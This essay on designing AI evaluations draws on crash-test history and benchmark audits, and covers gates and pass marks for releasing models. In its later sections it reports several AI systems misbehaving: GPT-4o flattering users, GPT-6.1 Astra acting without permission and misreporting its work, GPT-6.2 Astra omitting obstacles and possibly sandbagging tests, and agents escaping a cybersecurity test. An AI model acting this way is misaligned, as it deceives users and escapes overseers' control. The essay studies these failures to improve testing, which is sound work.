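The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995. In its first crash test, 40% of the width of the car's front hits a crushable barrier at 40 miles per hour. By 2012 nearly every model earned the top rating, "good", according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

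Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, cites an earlier study of frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats of cars with good ratings. Nearly a quarter were small-overlap crashes, in which only the outer edge of the car's front hits something. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, these crashes are so dangerous because the structures that absorb a crash by crumpling are mostly in the middle half of the front. A tree or pole that misses them pushes directly on the wheel and suspension, and can drive the wheel back into the driver's footwell.

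In 2012 IIHS added a test at the same speed in which a rigid barrier hits only 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side. Claims Journal (2012) listed the first results, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars:

| Rating | Cars (2012 models) |
|---|---|
| Good | Acura TL, Volvo S60 |
| Acceptable | Infiniti G |
| Marginal | Acura TSX, BMW 3 series, Lincoln MKZ, Volkswagen CC |
| Poor | Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Lexus IS 250/350, Audi A4, Lexus ES 350 |

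IIHS's *2012 Top Safety Picks* lists the BMW 3 series. The award required good ratings in four tests: the older frontal test, a side crash, roof strength and head restraints. None of these measured how well a car protects people in a small-overlap crash. Cheaper cars did no better in the small-overlap test, where only one of 12 small cars earned a good rating in July 2014, according to IIHS's *Status Report* (2014).

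A new test also has to track the requirement, which here is that people survive real crashes. IIHS compared driver deaths from 2012 to 2020 and found that drivers of cars rated good in the small-overlap test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The comparison covers all frontal crashes because crash records do not identify small-overlap ones. If small-overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the rating made no difference to the rest, a good rating would have roughly halved the risk of death in small-overlap crashes. That probably overstates the benefit, because newer designs may be safer in other ways, and IIHS adjusted for the type and weight of the car and for who was driving but does not mention the car's age.

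### Stronger protection on the side that testers hit

Manufacturers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many have no passenger. To see whether the improvements protected passengers too, it took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the other side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results:

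| SUV | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Did the two sides look alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Yes |
| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | No |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Yes |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | No |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. Engineers had removed the bumper covers to compare the two sides, but saw a difference only in the RAV4 and the Rogue. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but still crumpled much more on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side alone, which would not be visible.

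The evidence that one-sided strengthening explains the lower ratings comes from four of the seven models. Among the other three, the Encore's structure held up almost equally well on both sides, but the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be due to chance.

IIHS also ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Manufacturers sell many of the same designs in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the 40% test on that side. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it had previously run it only on the driver's side. The RAV4 protected both sides in the 40% test but only the driver's side in the small-overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the choice of test shaped the design. The makers were not necessarily trying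 to deceive anyone, since IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner.

IIHS started rating the passenger's side in 2017. Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Crash-Tests Compact SUVs for Passenger Safety* (2018) reported that in April 2018, five of seven compact SUVs earned a good rating and the Ford Escape earned a poor one. In The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018), an IIHS engineer said that Ford had reinforced only the driver's side for the 2017 model year. By 2023, nearly every model IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

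Each of these ratings is itself a weighted combination. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2012) combines ratings of the car's structure, the dummy's injuries and how the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement. A better result on one component can still offset a worse one. The Tucson was rated good overall on the passenger's side, although its structure there was only acceptable.

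Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, limits how much a high score in one broad area of safety can make up for a low score in another. Its 2026 protocol scores safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety separately, and sets a minimum in each area for every star level, so the weakest area caps the rating. If five stars required 80% in every area and four stars required 60% (invented minimums), a car with scores of 95%, 92%, 90% and 65% would get four stars, although its average is 85.5%. Euro NCAP still adds up points from different tests within an area, so a reader who cares about one kind of crash also needs the individual results.

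### One hard requirement at a time, then all at once

The small-overlap test is useful for diagnosis because it puts most of the load on one part of the car. A test case for an AI system can similarly isolate one difficulty. For example, an agent that handles refunds for an online shop might face a customer who returns a discounted coat on the last permitted day and writes from an unfamiliar email address, while the payment software stalls. If the agent refunds the wrong sum, the discount, the deadline, the email address or the software could be responsible. If the coat is discounted but the purchase is recent, the customer is known and the software works, the discount is the likely cause of a wrong refund.

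Such cases cannot show whether a system can handle the difficulties together, and systems often scored lower on CrossEval's combined tasks than on tasks testing either ability alone. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme example. It has 200 planning problems of ten kinds, such as scheduling shifts, routing delivery vehicles and choosing where to open warehouses. The model reads a full description of the problem and must produce a plan in a single reply, without the optimisation software a company would normally use.

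A program then checks every constraint separately, for example whether a warehouse can supply all the customers assigned to it. A plan that violates one constraint counts as infeasible, however good the rest of it is. A reply that the program can't read also counts as infeasible, which avoids the changing denominators that inflated some cybersecurity scores. If the plan is feasible, the program recalculates its cost or profit, ignoring the figure the model gave, and compares the result with the best possible value, as proved by the commercial solver Gurobi.

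| Model | Feasible plans | Average quality of feasible plans | Feasible and within 0.1% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 95.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 93.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 94.0% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 89.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 96.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 94.8% | 8.5% |

A company that saw only the quality column would choose Claude Opus 4.6, although the model failed to produce a feasible plan on more than half of the tasks and the quality figure leaves those tasks out.

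In the hardest problems, models had to divide tasks among a crew. Six models made 20 attempts each, and only one of the 120 attempts produced a feasible plan. Tso and colleagues explain that each constraint in these problems is easy to meet alone, but meeting all of them at once is hard. The models would probably have scored well on a suite that tested the constraints one at a time.

Tso and colleagues conclude that feasibility is the main bottleneck, which is true for a company that would accept a plan 95% as good as the best but less clear for one that needs the best plan. GPT-5.2-pro failed 70 of the 200 tasks because its plans were not feasible, and another 69 because its plans were feasible but not close enough to the best. For GPT-5.2, the counts were 72 and 86. Reporting the two kinds of failure separately lets each company work out its own main bottleneck. The scores are weak evidence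 about current systems, since all six models predate the leading ones of autumn 2026, and an agent that could run a solver would face a much easier task.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Even when a row in the table has cases, they may not test the requirement. τ-bench's customer-service tasks include requests that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Its database check gives the same result whether the agent correctly refuses or does nothing.

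*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returned empty responses. The agent could not look up a booking or read the rules, yet it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for a working agent based on GPT-4o.

Other airline results can be compared with this baseline, in which an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores for 14 models run with the same software on 50 public airline tasks. If the 38% applies to the same 50 tasks, an idle agent would pass 19 of them. At least seven of the models scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. DeepSeek R1 passed only five tasks, so it would have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an idle agent passes, either because it made changes it should have refused to make or because its runs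 broke down.

High scores are ambiguous too. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, passing 27 of 50 tasks. Nineteen of the tasks reward inaction, and in the other 31 the customer needed something done. Its success rate on those 31 could be anywhere from 26% (eight tasks), if it passed all 19 that reward inaction, to 87% (27 tasks), if it failed all 19. Publishing a separate score for each group would have removed the ambiguity.

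Zhu and colleagues built a checklist from problems like this, with two main conditions. A system should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and only completed tasks should pass. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they checked, seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

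They report one repair in detail, to CVE-Bench, the hacking benchmark on which GPT-4o crashed a server without using the intended flaw. Applying the checklist reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. For τ-bench, later evaluators have mostly worked around the faults. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Deleting faulty tasks does not make it any harder for an agent that does nothing to pass the remaining tasks that call for a refusal.

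Deleting every refusal task would be worse, because the agent is required to refuse some requests. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) chose τ-bench's successor, tau2-bench, partly because many of its tasks call for a refusal, and those are the tasks where scoring the outcome and scoring the agent's behaviour give different results. An evaluator can keep these tasks and make two changes. The first is to give credit for a refusal only if the agent looked up the booking and gave the customer the right reason. The second is to pair each refusal with a nearly identical request that the agent should grant, so that an agent can't score well by always refusing or always helping.

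### Testing the suite with seeded faults

An idle agent is the simplest system that ought to fail. A *seeded fault* is a defect that an evaluator puts into a system on purpose to see whether the suite detects it. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s under the name *mutation testing*. They make one small change to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and run the program's tests. If every test still passes, they would also miss the same mistake made by accident.

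To test the suite, the evaluator takes a version of the AI system that passes it, modifies it to violate one requirement, and runs the suite again. The result for that requirement should drop below its minimum, while the other results should barely change. If nothing drops, the suite lacks the right cases or the scoring cannot detect the fault. If several results drop, the fault had side effects or the cases do not isolate the requirements well.

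A small program placed between the agent and its tools seeds faults more reliably than an instruction telling the model to break a rule, which the model may refuse, forget or overdo. The program can skip an identity check or alter a payment in exactly the cases the evaluator chooses. The evaluator should also confirm from the records that each fault occurred, because otherwise the suite has no defect to detect.

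Some of the seeded faults should also be as rare as the rarest failure that would matter to users. Almost any suite will catch an agent that never checks anyone's identity, but rarer faults are easier to miss. If the agent skips the check in 5% of cases at random, a suite with 60 relevant cases has a 95% chance of including at least one skipped check. If it skips the check in 1% of cases, the chance is only 45%.

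The suite also needs a system that should pass every task, to check that passing is possible. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver that completes each task. They also advise investigating odd results, because a task that every agent fails may be impossible. In ConstraintBench's warehouse-location problems, for example, 85% of attempts produced a feasible plan, yet none of the six models came within 0.1% of the best cost on any of the 20 tasks. Tso and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the models, and they may be right, but the checker and the Gurobi solver could also be calculating cost differently. Running Gurobi's own plans through the checker would show whether they are.

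Seeded faults reveal only the kinds of gaps in a suite that somebody thought to look for. A suite that catches all five seeded faults could still miss a sixth kind. It helps if someone who did not write the test cases chooses the faults, and if every serious incident in real use becomes a new seeded fault.

### A suite for a refund agent

The shop's refund agent has five requirements. It must pay the refunds that the policy allows and no others, pay the right amount, pay only the account holder, pay each refund once, and tell the customer truthfully what happened. The evaluator writes 400 cases, all invented here:

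| Requirement | What makes the cases hard | Refund due | No payment expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Facts close to the policy's limits | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Amount | Discounts, delivery fees, partial returns | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Identity | The caller knows some of the account details | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Single payment | The payment software times out | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Truthful report | The payment is late or the bank rejects it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
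| All five together | All of the above | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The eligibility cases come in pairs, such as a return on day 30 and a return on day 31. In the combined cases, the customer requests refunds for two items but is entitled to only one, so the agent has to refund one and refuse the other. The checker records a result for every requirement in every case.

An AI model plays the customers, which adds a source of error. *Measurement Without Validity* describes research in which agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and simulated customers predicted the results for the first group less accurately. The evaluator therefore varies how the simulated customers write and has real people act out a sample of the cases.

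Before testing the agent, the evaluator tests the suite. An idle agent passes 100 of the 400 cases on the state of the database alone. Once the checker also requires the agent to look up the order and tell the customer the correct outcome, the idle agent passes none. A simple program that follows the policy exactly, with a person writing its messages, passes all 400. The evaluator then breaks this program in five ways:

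| Requirement | Seeded fault | Requirement's own cases passed | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Ignores the 30-day limit | 52 of 80 | Yes |
| Amount | Refunds the full price of discounted items | 38 of 60 | Yes |
| Identity | Skips the identity check | 30 of 60 | Yes |
| Single payment | Pays again after every time-out | 60 of 60 | No |
| Truthful report | Always tells the customer that the money is on its way | 30 of 60 | Yes |

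The suite's 60 cases for double payment could not detect it because the simulated payment software always timed out before sending any money, so trying again did no harm. The evaluator changes the software so that the money goes out before the time-out in half of the time-out cases, including half of the combined ones. The broken program now passes 30 of the 60 cases.

Only then does the evaluator test the real agent, whose developers have seen 100 practice cases but none of these 400. For simplicity, each case runs once:

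| Requirement | Its own cases | Combined cases |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 78 of 80 (98%) | 77 of 80 (96%) |
| Amount | 58 of 60 (97%) | 75 of 80 (94%) |
| Identity | 60 of 60 (100%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| Single payment | 33 of 60 (55%) | 45 of 80 (56%) |
| Truthful report | 59 of 60 (98%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| All five at once | | 41 of 80 (51%) |

The agent passed 288 of the 320 cases with one hard requirement, or 90%. If a report gave only this figure, readers would not learn that the agent pays some customers twice.

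The agent paid twice in 35 of the combined cases, and in 27 of those it did everything else correctly. Preventing double payments would therefore raise the number of fully correct cases from 41 to 68, while perfecting the other four requirements would raise it only to 45. The developers could prevent double payments without relying on the agent's judgement by having the payment software reject a second refund for the same item.

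After the repair, the evaluator needs new time-out cases, because the developers have studied the old ones. The final report lists both columns of results, the idle agent's score, the seeded faults that the suite caught, and the exact version of the agent. It also notes that the failure rate for identity checks could still be up to about 5%, even though all 60 were correct. The shop has to decide separately whether these results are good enough to release the agent.

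### Tracing a headline score to its parts

Readers of public benchmark results can seldom follow a score back in this way. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a format that gives every score a path with five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | The collection that published the result | Artificial Analysis |
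| Benchmark | One set of questions with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on one part of one version of the benchmark. Two results labeled "MATH" may therefore measure different things, and a warning about missing information can apply to only one of them.

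Reuel and colleagues applied the format to about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Software collected much of this information automatically, so some of the missing settings may exist in places it did not search.

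The path ends at a scoring rule for part of a benchmark, and benchmark builders usually divide their questions by subject or programming language. A path could correctly lead to "customer service, refunds, accuracy" without showing the double payments. The refund suite also needs to link the metric to the requirement it tests, and that requirement to the individual cases.

### Cost, ageing and training to the test

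A suite like this costs more than one average over ready-made questions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists computing costs of $10.73 to $180.49 for individual models on the 50 airline tasks, or about $0.21 to $3.61 per task. At those prices, 400 refund cases would cost roughly $90 to $1,440. Also running five broken versions of the agent would multiply the bill by six, but the evaluator can seed the faults in a simple program or a cheap model instead, as in the example, because these runs test the suite and not the agent. They need repeating only when the suite changes.

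People's time costs more, since checking 400 cases at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours. A shop with a smaller budget could write fewer cases for requirements whose failure does little harm, but it should not leave a row empty. Even ten cases would probably have revealed that the agent paid twice after time-outs.

Suites also become outdated, and the timeline in IIHS (2025) shows several ways to update them. IIHS ended its roof-strength test in 2022, after 13 years, because nearly every car earned a good rating and a federal standard now required similar strength. After research showed that people were still dying in more severe side crashes, it made the side test harder by using a heavier barrier and a higher speed, which together raised the crash energy by 82%. It also extended the original frontal test by adding a dummy in the back seat, where protection had lagged behind the front.

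AI benchmark suites stop being useful sooner than crash tests do, but some parts last longer than others. A new returns policy might invalidate the 80 eligibility cases without affecting the requirement to pay each refund once. The evaluator can keep the table of requirements and replace the cases for one requirement at a time. A requirement that every system passes should still have a few cases, because a later version of the agent could lose an ability that an earlier one had.

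The objection that developers will train against the suite is the most serious, because published results reward them for doing so. Cicchino surveyed Volvo dealers after the S60's good result in 2012. Sales of the model were 41% higher in the week after the announcement than in the week before, which had been unusually slow, and about 16% higher than in the week before that. Even the smaller increase would matter to a manufacturer.

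Designing for the test can have benefits, since cars redesigned for the small-overlap test seem to protect drivers better. The trouble came from which side of the car hit the barrier, a detail that should have made no difference. An evaluator can vary such details in every case, including names, products, amounts, wording and the order of events, so that the easiest way to pass is to meet the requirement.

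Hidden test cases also help, provided the system being tested can't find them. Zhu and colleagues describe how KernelBench, a benchmark of computing tasks, left the correct answers in memory, where an agent could read them. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems that build customer-service agents. The builder gets a company's records and a client to question, and the finished agent then serves simulated customers the builder has never seen. The best builder, Claude Opus 5 working through Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of these simulations. The test should also use the product that customers get. IIHS buys most of its cars from ordinary dealers, and an AI evaluator can likewise use the public service instead of a version the developer supplies for testing.

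A large gap between scores on the practice and hidden cases suggests that the developers have fitted the agent to the practice set. The absence of a gap is less informative, because both sets may leave out the same cases. If IIHS had kept the exact position of its barrier secret but always placed it on the driver's side, it would still have learned nothing about passenger safety.

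## Setting pass marks and deciding on release

To decide whether to release its refund agent, the shop needs a pass mark for each requirement as well as test results. With any mark, it could release an inadequate system (a false pass) or hold back a sound one (a false fail).

### Setting the mark from the cost of each mistake

Suppose an inadequate agent would cost the shop $45,000 in double payments and repairs, while holding back a sound one would cost $5,000 in delay. If p is the probability that the agent misses its minimum, releasing it is the cheaper choice on average when

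p < cost of a false fail / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail)

The limit here is 5,000/50,000, or 10%. If the two mistakes cost the same, it would be 50%.

To turn this limit into a pass mark, the shop needs a rough idea of how reliable the candidate agents are. Suppose an agent must avoid paying twice in at least 95% of time-outs. Of 100 candidates, half do so in 98% of time-outs and half in only 94%. The evaluator runs each candidate on 200 time-out cases.

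| Pass mark | Sound agents rejected (of 50) | Inadequate agents accepted (of 50) | Total cost | Total cost if both mistakes cost $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18.6 | 0.3 | $107,000 | $94,000 |
| 97.5% | 10.7 | 0.9 | $93,000 | $58,000 |
| 97% | 5.4 | 2.1 | $120,000 | $37,000 |
| 96.5% | 2.5 | 4.1 | $199,000 | $33,000 |
| 96% | 1.0 | 7.3 | $336,000 | $42,000 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 17.0 | $767,000 | $86,000 |

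The least harmful pass mark is 97.5% when a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false fail, and 96.5% when they do equal harm. Setting the pass mark at the requirement itself, 95%, would let through a third of the inadequate agents.

### Leaving room for measurement error

Evaluators rarely know the mix of candidates in advance, so they often require the lower end of a confidence interval, rather than the score itself, to reach the minimum. With a one-sided 95% interval, a system exactly at the minimum has at most a 5% chance of passing. For the refund agent's 200 cases, this rule sets the pass mark at 98%, close to the mark with the lowest figure in the first cost column.

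Larger samples make the rule less harsh on sound systems:

| Time-out cases | Most double payments allowed | Pass mark | Chance that a 98% agent passes | Chance that a 99% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 40% | 74% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% | 63% | 95% |
| 400 | 12 | 97% | 94% | almost 100% |

With 100 cases, the shop would reject most agents that succeed 98% of the time, although they comfortably exceed the minimum. Before testing, an evaluator should therefore work out how often the planned test would reject a system good enough to release.

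The interval accounts only for chance in which cases the evaluator drew. If the checker misses some double payments, or the test cases are easier than real ones, a larger sample narrows the interval without correcting the error.

### The price of many gates

If a system that meets every requirement faces 20 independent gates, each with a 5% chance of a false fail, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reducing that to 5% would require a false-fail chance of about 0.26% at each gate. Results on related requirements usually rise and fall together, so the real figure is often below 64%, but it can still be high.

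False passes, unlike false fails, do not build up as gates are added. A system that misses one requirement gets through only if the gate for that requirement wrongly passes it, however many other gates there are. The evaluator therefore does not need to make each gate stricter as their number grows, and can concentrate on reducing false fails.

Larger samples help most. With 1,000 cases per gate, an agent that succeeds on 98% of cases would have less than a 1% chance of failing any of 20 gates set at a 95% minimum, but the evaluator would need 20,000 cases. Using fewer gates requires no extra cases. Only requirements whose failure would make the system unfit need a gate, and the evaluator can report the rest without a pass mark.

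A retest on new cases also works if the evaluator fixes the rule in advance. If an adequate system has a 5% chance of failing each gate, one retest cuts that to 0.25%, which leaves about a 5% chance of failing at least one of the 20 gates. But retests also help inadequate systems. One with a 5% chance of passing a single attempt has a 9.75% chance of passing at least one of two, and a better than even chance over 14, so without a limit, a developer who keeps retesting will eventually pass. When one retest is allowed, the evaluator can compensate by making both attempts slightly harder, so that a system at the minimum has a 2.5% chance of passing each.

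### An update that users liked: GPT-4o in April 2025

A pass mark is no use for a requirement that nobody tests. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

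A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines discourage it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user trial.

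The trial was a poor check for this fault because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the training rewards. To some extent, the trial only confirmed that training had made the model more pleasing. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

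The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy or testers' impressions.

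This is OpenAI's own account, written with hindsight. It gives no figures for how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't conclude from it that testers' doubts alone should block a release. OpenAI describes the choice as launching or withholding the update, but it could also have delayed the update for a few days, written a test for what bothered the testers, and run both the old and new versions through it.

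### A model that finished more tasks: GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In internal tests, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work (quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

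An agent that pushes through obstacles finishes more tasks, but some of those obstacles are limits it should respect. An average of task completion and obedience could therefore rise while obedience falls.

It is unclear how far OpenAI relied on a fixed pass mark when it scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name. Doing worse than a predecessor did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6, whose system card (safety report) says that it had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The drop may have been smaller that time, and OpenAI may also have become stricter after July 2026, when its agents escaped a cybersecurity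 test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

Comparing a release with the last version is also a weak substitute for setting a minimum. If a company lets each release score one point lower than the one before, ten releases can lose ten points without any of them failing. The last version may not have been good enough either. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, also took unauthorised actions in simulations with the standard safeguards off.

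OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its system card, which describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. However, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Accurate reporting was one of the two requirements that GPT-6.1 had failed, so OpenAI had apparently not fully fixed the problem. The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the shelved GPT-6.1, so it doesn't show how much had improved since September.

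Buyers could learn little about this from the launch figures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model beat its predecessor by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. That score includes partial credit. Harvey LAB-AA, another benchmark in the launch, is closer to what a law firm needs, because its main measure gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation.

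### Separate thresholds for separate risks

Some developers write their release rules into a safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an internal policy that determines which precautions the company takes depending on the risks a model presents (Fortune (2026)). It rates each area of risk separately, and GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model released with it, GPT-6.2 Sol, received these ratings:

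| Risk area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

Critical is the highest level. In cybersecurity, it means roughly that a model with the right tools could find unknown security flaws and attack well-protected systems without human help.

These thresholds differ from the refund agent's gates because a model that crosses one has not failed. Instead, the company must apply stronger safeguards, and release depends on whether they are good enough. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. The company released it in September 2026 but planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

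Even with written thresholds, people have to choose the tests, decide whether the results mean a threshold has been crossed, and decide whether the safeguards suffice. For GPT-6.2, someone had to decide which results to trust, because OpenAI's own tests at the High biological level showed a slight decline, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found a mixture.

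Competition can lead a company to accept more risk by raising the cost of a false fail. If a rival's new product raised the shop's cost of delay from $5,000 to $20,000, the acceptable probability of an inadequate agent would rise from 10% to 31%, although the agent would be no safer. A company also skews the calculation if it counts its own lost sales in full but leaves out harm to other people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated battle between OpenAI and Anthropic, which was days from its stock market debut when GPT-6.2 came out. The timing alone does not show that competition affected the decision. But a company that writes its own framework can also change it or interpret it generously, so an outside body with the power to delay a release would be a stronger safeguard than the framework alone.

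### The case against strict gates

Strict gates delay useful systems, and the people this harms are often not the people the gate protects. Defenders rely on vulnerability research and security testing, and OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter cyber safeguards on GPT-6.2 might constrain some of both (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026)). The formula for the pass mark includes this harm, provided somebody estimates it honestly. A company can reduce the harm by releasing the system in stages. OpenAI planned to give a separately approved group a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Approval takes time, though, and some legitimate researchers will not get it.

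Another objection is that gates give uncertain tests too much influence over a release. A faulty question can hold up a good model, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed for programming benchmarks. This justifies repairing the test, but discarding the result just because a release is waiting leaves the evaluator with less information. If a team examines only the tests its model failed, it will remove false fails but leave false passes in place. The team should check a sample of both passed and failed tests before anyone decides on the release, and apply any correction to every model it has tested.

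Gates also give developers a reason to train to the mark. Averages do too, but a gate puts all the pressure on one number. Scores that bunch just above the mark across many versions are a warning sign. Hidden cases help, but models are getting better at recognising tests. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects it held back on some biological tests, although the evidence is indirect. Realistic cases are harder to recognise as tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's tasks in Codex, its coding tool. Even a convincing simulation can leave out situations that arise later, so the evaluator should compare the test results with the model's behaviour after release.

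### When nobody can measure the requirement yet

Evaluators sometimes know that a requirement matters before they have a reliable test for it. Leaving it off the scorecard has the same effect as giving every system a pass. They should mark it "not measured" on the scorecard, name the person who will decide, and set a date for a first test.

The decision depends largely on whether the company can undo a release. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day. It could not do this with an open-weight model, which people download and run on their own computers. In July 2025 it postponed releasing one to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (AiNews). A false pass does more harm when the release can't be undone, so such a release needs stronger evidence.

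If a failure would be serious, a company can treat a requirement as failed until tests show that it is met. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber concerns.

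If a failure would be limited and reversible, a restricted release may be reasonable. The shop doesn't know, for example, whether people will learn to talk the agent into refunds they aren't owed. It could let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 on its own and send larger ones to staff. This caps the loss on each refund while the shop collects the cases it needs to write a test. It works only if the shop also limits the number of small refunds, because 1,000 wrong payments of $50 cost as much as one of $50,000.

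A company can also use testers' impressions in release decisions if it decides beforehand how they will count. For example, it could let any two testers who object in writing delay a release for a week while colleagues turn their complaint into test cases. Some of these delays will prove unnecessary, but the company can record how often that happens and change the rule.

### What to monitor after release

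Agencies in Nepal set up surveillance for vitamin deficiencies only after beriberi had appeared. The refund shop should start monitoring on the day of release, and should measure each gated requirement in the same way as in the tests so that the figures are comparable. Five things are worth following:

- the failure rate on each requirement, separately for important groups of customers
- serious failures, counted and read one by one
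- how often staff correct or override the agent
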